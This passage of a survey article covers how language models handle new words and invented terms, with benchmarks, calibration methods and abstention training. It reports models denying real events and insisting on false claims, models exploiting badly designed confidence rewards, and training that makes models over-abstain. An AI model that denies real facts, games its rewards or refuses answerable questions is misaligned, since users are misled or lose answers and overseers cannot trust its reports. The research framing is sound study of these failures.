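Many of the words came from a program that searched 12.8 million documents, including newspapers, chat messages, video comments and transcribed speech, as well as about 207,000 search-engine snippets. It looked for forms missing from the existing vocabulary, common patterns of coinage, and phrases such as "the neologism X", and found 3.9 million candidates. A classifier ranked them, and a language model judged the top 2,000, using dated examples to decide whether each word was new at the time. A model from another company rechecked the doubtful cases. A human annotator then checked 200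 accepted words and approved 95.5% of them. Most of the final list, 2,954 entries, came from books by specialists in Korean neologisms.

The researchers dated each word to the year of the earliest use they could find with the right meaning. Their dates were within a year of lexicographers' dates for 90% of the words they could check. A word may still have circulated earlier, so some words counted as newer than a model's cutoff could have been in its training data. The list leaves out new senses of old words because they are hard to date.

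Kim and colleagues tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026, using the release month where a developer published no cutoff. The models had to define each word on its own, define it given one real sentence, and choose which of four expressions filled a gap in a sentence. A definition counted as correct only if it fully matched the word's meaning. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, first for words from before the model's cutoff and then for words from after it.

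| Model | Word alone | With one sentence | Choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9% / 25.8% | 71.9% / 51.8% | 98.3% / 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5% / 19.5% | 70.0% / 41.5% | 97.8% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% / 11.2% | 62.2% / 41.8% | 92.8% / 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% / 7.1% | 45.2% / 31.6% | 90.5% / 84.4% |
| Average, 13 proprietary models | 34.7% / 11.1% | 51.7% / 31.2% | 91.1% / 83.3% |
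| Average, 8 open models | 11.1% / 1.1% | 31.4% / 15.3% | 76.5% / 59.8% |

Kim and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that models can infer a word's meaning from one usage. Even when given a sentence containing the word, the proprietary models failed to define more than two thirds of the words from after their cutoffs. The four-way choice is much easier, partly because a model can rule out the expressions that don't fit. The newest models were also tested on few words. GPT-5.6 Sol's 100%, for example, comes from only 22 questions.

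Models could define some post-cutoff words without help, mostly words whose parts reveal their meaning. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the most transparent post-cutoff words but only 1.9% of the least transparent, which suggests that they mostly worked the meanings out from the parts. The same method can also produce errors. Some models read *naesegabul* as two existing words side by side, although it is a shortened phrase.

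Models also do poorly on words from just before their cutoff. Kim and colleagues give figures for 12 models with published cutoffs, which defined between 0.5% and 30% of the words from their own cutoff years. In an analysis of five of these models, the range was 13% to 30%, which the paper presents as holding whatever a model's overall ability. That narrower range comes from the choice of models.

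This is probably because people keep writing about a new word for years after it appears. In the researchers' collection, words that were at most a year old at the cutoff appeared in a median of 6 documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. A model's knowledge therefore declines gradually as the cutoff approaches. A model may have learned almost nothing about a product launched two months before its official cutoff, even if its training data included some articles about the launch.

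These scores might be higher with more reasoning, since Kim and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting.

KoAGE also tests whether models can coin words. A single model given the parts of a real neologism combined them by the same method as Korean speakers, such as blending or abbreviation, in 82% of cases. Groups of four agents in a simulated online community, who were not given the parts, matched the human method in 48% of the cases where they settled on a name. A single model given only the concept did no better than the groups, so most of the difference came from having the parts.

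### How much do usage examples help?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, also found that examples help. They tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that first appeared in online news between 2020 and 2024. A usage example raised the average score for definitions from 5.93 to 7.18 out of 10, and GPT-5.4's from 7.49 to 8.69. Scores without examples fell steadily for more recent words, and adding examples made the decline smaller.

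KoNeoBench's scores look much better than KoAGE's, but the scales differ. Its ten-point scale also counts fluency and factuality, so a well-written definition can earn points while missing part of the meaning. Gemini graded the answers and gave slightly higher scores than a lexicographer who checked 250 of them. Both benchmarks draw on the same annual surveys of Korean neologisms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tests would be.

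Examples also helped with a simpler task. When the models had to assign each word to one of 16 broad categories, such as politics or health, average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 50.7%. This suggests that without an example, models often couldn't tell even roughly what a word was about. When asking a model about a strange word, pasting in the whole sentence is therefore likely to work better than giving the word alone.

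Zhao and colleagues took 1,058 Chinese expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. Adding a few examples to the prompt corrected many of the definitions, but a noticeable share remained wrong even with three examples.

### Learning a word from its definition

A definition in the prompt should help more than an example because it states the meaning directly. When the word appears again, attention brings in information from the definition, which the model can use in its answer. The definition doesn't change the model's weights, so it helps only while it remains in the input.

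To measure this ability, researchers use nonce words, which are words made up for a test. In WinoDict, a 2023 benchmark, Eisenschlos and colleagues put an invented word and its definition into sentences where the right answer depends on the word's meaning. One such sentence might be "Anna paid Maria because she had trebbed the car." Here "she" is Maria if "treb" means "repair", and Anna if it means "damage". The model can't have learned "treb" in training, so it has to apply the definition rather than just repeat it.

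An employee might tell an assistant that the blue freeze starts on Monday and ask whether she can update the company's help pages on Wednesday. Without a definition, the model may reasonably take "blue freeze" to mean a code freeze, a common name for a period when programmers make no changes, and wrongly advise her to wait.

Suppose the prompt also includes the line "Blue freeze: the week before a product launch, when nobody may change the billing system." The model can answer that she may go ahead, because help pages are not part of the billing system. It can also infer that a change to invoice rounding would have to wait.

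A one-line definition leaves out a lot, though. If she asks who can approve an emergency fix, the definition doesn't help, and the model may invent a typical answer, such as the head of engineering, even though it can otherwise use the term correctly.

Definitions may also have less effect when a model has already learned something about a word. Kim and colleagues asked models how each neologism was formed, first from the word alone and then with its definition. For the proprietary models, the definition raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words from after the training cutoff but only 3.3 points for earlier ones. The researchers conclude that even a correct definition does little to change a model's existing analysis of a familiar word.

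A simpler explanation for much of this is that a definition adds little if the model has already learned the meaning. Among the earlier words, definitions improved accuracy by 5.3 points for those the model had failed to define and by 0.2 points for those it had defined correctly. Kim and colleagues read this difference as support for their view, but it would also appear if definitions of known words were redundant. Some of the remaining errors also occur where human annotators disagree, such as at the boundary between abbreviations and blends.

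A more direct test would define a familiar word in a way that contradicts its usual sense, then check whether the model kept to that definition throughout a long conversation. For instance, a company might use "freeze" for a week in which everyone rushes out changes. None of these four neologism benchmarks does this. The trouble that models have with new senses suggests that the usual meaning could return, but the models that had this trouble were not given definitions.

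### Denying that real things exist

Besides generating made-up meanings for new terms, a model can make the opposite error and generate text denying that a real product, event or person exists.

On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine WIRED asked several AI services why it had happened. According to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, WIRED used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the search service Perplexity. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes that Claude and Google's service did not make this mistake.

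WIRED called the denials expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the first failure was probably a failure to search. A Perplexity spokesperson said that company's error occurred because its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computation to it.

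The Tow Center's explanation that ChatGPT did not run a search is convincing, but it only explains why ChatGPT had no news of the event. A model whose training data ends in September 2024 has no evidence about whether an event happened in January 2026. ChatGPT could have replied that it had no information about the event and that the news might be too recent, but it treated the absence of information as proof that nothing had happened.

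Other cases followed the same pattern. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that when Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 without an internet connection, the model denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (January 2026), Earp describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. The chatbot made a false claim about recent history and then insisted on it.

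A model can doubt that something new is real even after finding it in search results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, quotes summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found news from 2026 but considered that it might be satire or an alternate reality. In another case it classed GPT-5.2, a real product, as speculative. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the disbelief mostly wasted time. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the same model editing a factual newsletter about events in 2025 and treating it as fiction. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

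These cases show that denial happens, but not how often. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of questions about notable world events, comes close to measuring the rate. Accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, around and after the tested models' cutoffs, and most models refused more often. But a refusal rate doesn't count denials. To measure those properly, researchers would ask models about real post-cutoff events without search, and report denials as a share of all questions, separately from abstentions and guesses.

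Models are also bad at identifying when their training data ends. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic states January 2025. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021 instead of August 2023. The thin coverage of recent months may explain this too. An early estimate does no harm if the model allows for the time that has passed since then, but a model that treats that date as the present will mistake real news for a story about the future.

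### Could training against hallucination make denial worse?

Training a model on questions about invented terms could teach it to deny that real terms exist. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 such questions and rewards every answer that doesn't explain the term. "I don't recognise this" and "this does not exist" are both correct every time, so the training doesn't favour the more cautious answer. If users then ask about 100 terms that the model doesn't recognise, of which 20 are invented and 80 are new, rare or private, a model that always answers "this does not exist" will be wrong 80 times.

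A model may have little basis for telling new real terms from invented ones. In the Gemma and Llama models that Ferrando and colleagues studied, the feature for unknown names also activated on more than half of the songs released after the cutoff. Training a model to deny that something exists when such a feature activates would probably make it deny real songs as well as invented ones. Tests like PhantomBench can't detect this error, because every item is invented and denial is always correct.

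This argument concerns what training could do, and the cases above don't confirm it. The Maduro denials fit, but outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI's or Perplexity's training encouraged them. A comment on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests a different cause, which is also a guess. Google may have trained the model to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to try to take control of a model. Such training might make a model suspicious of any surprising document.

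To test the idea, a developer could train two copies of a model, including invented terms in the training of only one, and compare how often each denies that real things from after the cutoff exist. If the copy trained on invented terms did worse, mixing real post-cutoff terms into the training questions should help. "This does not exist" would then sometimes be wrong, so training would encourage the model to say only that it doesn't recognise the term.

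## Estimating confidence before an answer is given

A developer can use separate software to decide when to refuse, rather than relying on the model to generate a refusal. The software computes a confidence score for each question and shows the user "I don't recognise this term" if the score is below a threshold. This is useful because, in many models, internal signs of unfamiliarity are only weakly linked to what the model writes. Most scores require a draft answer, which the software holds back until it has decided whether to show it.

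The system answers question $x$ if the score $g(x)$ is at least the threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise abstains. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but makes the system abstain on more questions it could have answered correctly.

### Calibration and ranking

To measure calibration in the weather forecaster's sense, where 70% confidence means being right about 70% of the time, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

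$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Ranking is a separate matter, usually measured by AUROC (or just AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get six right:

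| System | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Y | 95% | 90% | 39 points | 1 |

System X is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten answers the same confidence, so any threshold accepts all of them or none. A threshold of 92% removes every error from System Y, even though Y is very overconfident. The developer would need labelled examples to find that threshold, because Y's percentages are so far from its real accuracy.

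A model can overestimate its chances of success overall and still tend to give higher estimates to the problems it solves. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. The AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. The model resolved three of the eight conjectures it had rated at 80% to 89%, and only two of the 42 it had rated at 50% to 59%.

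A useful confidence score for unfamiliar terms must be lower for false definitions of invented terms than for correct definitions of rare ones. Hardly any of the studies below test this directly.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. The software can average the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, or measure how widely the model spread its probability at each position. That spread is the entropy:

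$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that exporting entropy adds a computing overhead of about 2.4%. The method works only if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

Token probabilities combine uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. A model may be sure that something is a beetle but hesitate between "a beetle" and "a species of beetle". A model can also have little uncertainty about its next token when its answer is wrong. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested small models on five standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice or yes/no questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right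 and wrong answers.

Mason and Anand tested unfamiliar terms. They gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 100 questions about verifiable facts and 100 that had no correct answer, including questions about non-existent people and fictional diseases. Token entropy had an AUC of 0.757. Without any checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable, meaning a right answer or a justified abstention. When the system checked the 30% of responses with the highest entropy and replaced the fabrications it found with abstentions, this rose to 90.2%. Checking the longest responses instead gave 87.6%, so much of the benefit did not require token probabilities.

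The answerable questions covered general subjects such as geography and history, so the test can't show how often entropy would flag correct answers about rare terms. The signal reversed for citations, where made-up references had lower entropy than real ones, presumably because a model can write "Smith et al., 2024" fluently without recalling any particular paper.

Token probabilities are also poor at locating the false part of a longer answer. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built the HalluEntity dataset from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, called entities, and labelled 15% of them hallucinated. For example, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" gives the right date but the wrong place.

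They then scored the units with token probabilities from 17 other models. With Llama 3 8B, both plain probability and entropy had an AUROC of 0.57. At the best threshold for plain probability, only 18% of the flagged units were false, barely more than the 15% expected from random flagging. Names and dates are hard to predict, so these methods flag them whether or not they are true. The models were also least certain at the start of a sentence, whereas ChatGPT's errors were most common at the end.

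Focus, a more elaborate method, scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words that the model attends to. It reached 0.78, but only 38% of the units it flagged were false. ChatGPT wrote the biographies and other models scored them, so these results measure how surprising the text was to a second model. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have worked better.

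Progress on this dataset has been modest. In *Enoki* (2026), prompting GPT-5.2 to find the errors gave an AUROC of 0.776. The best system, which extracts facts from the text and verifies them, reached 0.797. On a measure that gives more weight to false alarms, the gain over Focus was larger, at 0.55 compared with 0.40.

### Confidence stated in words

A system can also prompt the model for a confidence estimate, which uses a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three versions. The model can give one number for its answer, list two candidate answers with a probability for each, or spread 100% over several candidates and "none of the above". A single number is the easiest to use, but the model may produce it without considering other answers. In a related method, the system prompts the model to judge whether its draft answer is true and uses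 the probability of the token "True" as the confidence estimate.

Leading models are reasonably well calibrated on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors of about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 34 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, models that state similar confidence can differ in accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%.

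*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence generally rose with accuracy but did not fall enough as questions got harder, so overconfidence grew with difficulty. This suggests that models may be overconfident about unfamiliar terms, and the available results support this.

In Mason and Anand's experiments, the AUC for stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below chance. The models were most confident about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. A system that let through only high-confidence answers would therefore have favoured fabrications over facts. The scoring may exaggerate this effect. If a refusal counted as correct for an unanswerable question, as in the main experiment, a model that refused and then stated low confidence would have lowered the AUC, even though both responses were appropriate. All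 four models are small, and larger ones may not show the same pattern.

Models also state high confidence in legal citations they have fabricated. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked models about Saudi and European data protection law and included trap questions with no valid answer. Fabricated citations had an average stated confidence of 0.91, close to the 0.95 for correct responses. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have let through 91% of the fabrications.

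Models may be overconfident partly because they favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in an answer it had given with its confidence in the same answer from a user. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the user supplied them but as high as 60% when the model did. Presenting a draft definition to the model as if it came from the user might therefore give a more realistic confidence estimate, although it could also lower confidence in correct definitions.

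### Agreement among repeated samples

A system can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, instead of asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). The software draws several answers at random, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so differences in wording don't count as disagreement.

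Suppose a user asks about "Penapis lusitanica", an invented species from HalluLens. The model might give five definitions:

1. A beetle native to Portugal
2. A Portuguese species of beetle
3. A flowering shrub from Portugal
4. A sea snail found off Portugal
5. A Portuguese wasp

The two beetle definitions form one group, and each of the others forms its own. The groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

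$$-(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy of five answers ranges from 0 bits, when they all match, to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, when they all differ. A system with a threshold of 1 bit would abstain here, even though each definition might be worded confidently.

Mudgal reports a case in which a small Qwen model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, but gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. The entropy of those five answers was 1.92 bits, above the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

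Refusals need separate treatment because five replies of "I don't recognise this species" also have an entropy of zero, and the system should pass that message on to the user. Long definitions are also a problem, because two correct descriptions of a real beetle may mention different details and therefore not imply each other.

The main drawback of estimating semantic entropy by sampling answers is the computation required. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the procedure typically requires about ten full answers, and the number of comparisons between them grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs to compare. A probe can instead estimate semantic entropy from a single run of the model, with some loss of accuracy.

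Semantic entropy outperformed token-level measures in the 2024 experiments, but later comparisons are less favourable. It also ranks answers better than it estimates accuracy. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports one test on Llama 3.2 1B in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 but a calibration error of 45 percentage points. On another dataset, its AUROC was only 0.54.

These comparisons used ordinary question sets. How well semantic entropy separates invented terms from rare real ones seems to be untested.

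### Probes on hidden states

The probes described earlier can also serve as confidence scores. The developer needs access to the model's hidden states, and the labelled examples can be expensive to make. Once trained, though, a linear probe adds almost no computation.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. They trained both linear probes and versions that also make small changes to the model's weights using a technique called LoRA.

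The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B on long general answers (LongFact), long medical answers (HealthBench) and trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Semantic entropy was no better than token entropy here, even though it takes much more computation. All the methods did best on trivia, so results from short trivia questions probably overstate how well a method will work on a paragraph explaining an unfamiliar term.

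The probes are still not very reliable. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the best probes caught about 70% of the hallucinated items in long answers. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Obeso and colleagues also built a system that stops writing and abstains as soon as any token's score passes a threshold. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised accuracy on attempted questions, but cutting hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this trade-off impractical.

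The probes were not tested on invented terms, which could be difficult for a detector of false names. In "Penapis lusitanica is a beetle native to Portugal", the only invented name came from the user, and beetles and Portugal are both real. The error is in connecting the three, and the probes do not specifically target errors of this kind, although they sometimes flag whole phrases.

### When every sample gives the same false meaning

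All five imaginary definitions of Penapis lusitanica mention Portugal, because *lusitanica* is Latin for "Portuguese". If the user had asked only where the species lives, the model might have answered "Portugal" every time. The semantic entropy would then be zero, and the system would treat an answer about a non-existent animal as certain.

The same thing could easily happen with "you can't lick a badger twice". The words suggest one reading so strongly that most samples would probably agree on it. Semantic entropy should therefore work best when the model has no clue to a term's meaning, and worst when the term's parts suggest one. Agreement shows that the model tends to give one answer, which may come from the words alone. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so it was not meant to catch consistent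 misreadings.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much consistent errors matter on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They counted an error as consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and both question sets. The probes in the table were trained on one set and tested on the other.

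| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column because the researchers had selected those errors for their consistency. Every other method also got worse, which is more informative. Varying errors became rarer in larger models, but consistent errors did not. If that continues, methods based on agreement will catch a shrinking share of the mistakes.

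For the last row, the researchers fed the answer to a different model and combined probes on both models' hidden states. This helped because consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. A second model may help less with invented terms, because it can interpret "lusitanica" or the badger phrase the same way as the first. None of the studies covered here tested this.

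Models make the same kind of error on other datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found more high-certainty hallucinations when it made sampling less random, so sampling needs to be random enough for a model's answers to differ.

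### Choosing a threshold with conformal abstention

Conformal abstention uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, start with $n$ questions whose answers they know. For each one, the system computes a confidence score and records whether the model's answer is right. Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the share of these questions on which a system with threshold $\lambda$ would give a wrong answer. The method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

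$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate. With 100 examples and a limit of 10%, the system may give at most 9 wrong answers on the examples. The formula allows 9 instead of 10 as a margin for the next, unseen question. The probability of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 10%, averaged over the possible sets of examples.

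The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, not just those attempted, so a system that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong still meets a 10% limit.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro, scoring each answer by how many of ten random samples matched it. On puzzles about people's schedules, with a 10% limit on errors and 3,200 labelled examples, the system answered 6.5% to 8.2% of the test questions wrongly and abstained on 11% to 12%. When token probabilities were used as the score, the error rate was similar but the system abstained on 22%. A better score therefore reduces unnecessary abstention, though the guarantee holds even with a poor one.

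The guarantee applies only when new questions come from the same source as the examples. Suppose a developer sets the threshold on trivia questions and users then ask about 100 invented idioms. If the model consistently gives one false meaning for each of 60 idioms, all 60 explanations could pass, and the error rate would be 60% instead of 10%.

Much smaller changes can break the guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold to keep the error rate within 10%, then changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate rose to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of questions the system answered fell from 67% to 36%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the temperature or the numerical precision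 of the weights could also undermine the guarantee, even when the questions stayed the same.

One remedy is to include invented, rare and recent terms among the examples, in roughly the proportions in which users ask about them, though the limit still applies only to the average error rate across all questions. If 5% of questions concern invented terms, a system could explain every one of them as real and stay within a 10% limit, as long as its other errors came to no more than 5% of all questions. A separate limit for invented terms would prevent this, but the system would have to identify which terms are invented to apply it.

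Neologisms make it harder to keep the examples representative, because people keep coining words after the developer has set the threshold. The prompt experiment needed only a few hundred new labelled examples to restore the guarantee, but for neologisms someone would first have to find the new words and define them.

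## Training models to say they do not know

A confidence filter can hold back a made-up definition, but the model still writes one. Developers can instead train the model itself to abstain, either by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals or by rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning. These methods can fairly easily make a model abstain more often, but getting it to abstain on the right questions is much harder. Few experiments have tested these methods on invented terms.

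### Refusals based on the model's own mistakes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early method in *R-Tuning*. They had a model answer each question in a training set once and sorted the questions by whether it was right. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" for the questions it had got right and "I am unsure" for the rest. A variant sorts the questions without an answer key, by sampling ten answers to each and marking the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. The fine-tuning still uses the correct answers.

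Meta used a related procedure in post-training Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists six steps:

1. Take a passage from the data used for base training.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge each answer against the passage.
5. Have it also rate how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as a training example.

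Suppose a passage states that a certain beetle lives in Peru. If Llama 3 keeps naming other countries when asked where the beetle lives, it is trained to refuse the question. If it keeps answering "Peru", it doesn't need that training.

A fixed list of "unanswerable" questions would not work as well, because models differ in what they have learned. The model being trained could answer some questions on the list, and training it to refuse them would teach it to withhold facts. Some questions outside the list would come with expert answers that the model could not have given, and Kang and colleagues found that such examples teach a model to make up specifics. Meta likewise wanted this stage to make Llama 3 "know what it knows", not to teach it new facts.

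Even labels based on the model's own answers can cause over-abstention. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes part of the problem to similar questions with opposite labels. For example, a model may answer correctly when asked where one beetle lives but incorrectly when asked about a close relative. If its hidden states for the two questions are nearly the same, training it to refuse the second question can make it refuse both.

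Meta's account of this stage gives no before-and-after figures. The Llama 3.1 models' scores on HalluLens reflect all of Meta's post-training, so they don't show the effect of the refusals alone. Because the procedure draws every question from real training text, it mostly teaches the model to refuse questions about real things whose details it failed to learn, rather than questions about things that don't exist.

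### Rewards for abstention and for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The training procedure then makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable, and the others less probable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a three-way reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{abstention} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

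Under a three-way reward, a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training favours abstaining. Under a two-way reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer, the guess earns the same but abstaining earns −1, so training favours guessing.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for being accurate about that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

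$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probability forecasts. The table gives the average reward for the same 30% guess.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, the model earns the most reward by stating 30% confidence. That also earns more than "I don't know", which counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0. RLCR therefore teaches a model to keep guessing and state its confidence, so the user or some other software has to decide which answers to ignore.

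Damani and colleagues prove that the reward is highest when a model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability of being right. Other penalties can lack this property. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, even if the model states that probability accurately. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns more, at 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards, and that they lose accuracy mainly on harder questions.

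### Fewer errors, and some lost answers

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B without search, as shares of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
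| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by almost two thirds and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Comparing this model with the one trained with the two-way reward, which never abstained, gives a rough estimate of over-abstention. The three-way model gave about four fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 41 fewer wrong ones, which is a very good trade-off for most purposes.

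With retrieved documents in the prompt, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost more right answers. Averaged over four question sets without search, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and its right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

A bonus for abstaining worsened the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstention from 0 to 0.5 in the version with documents, wrong answers fell by another 3.6 points, but right answers fell by about 6.

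### When training produces a model that always abstains

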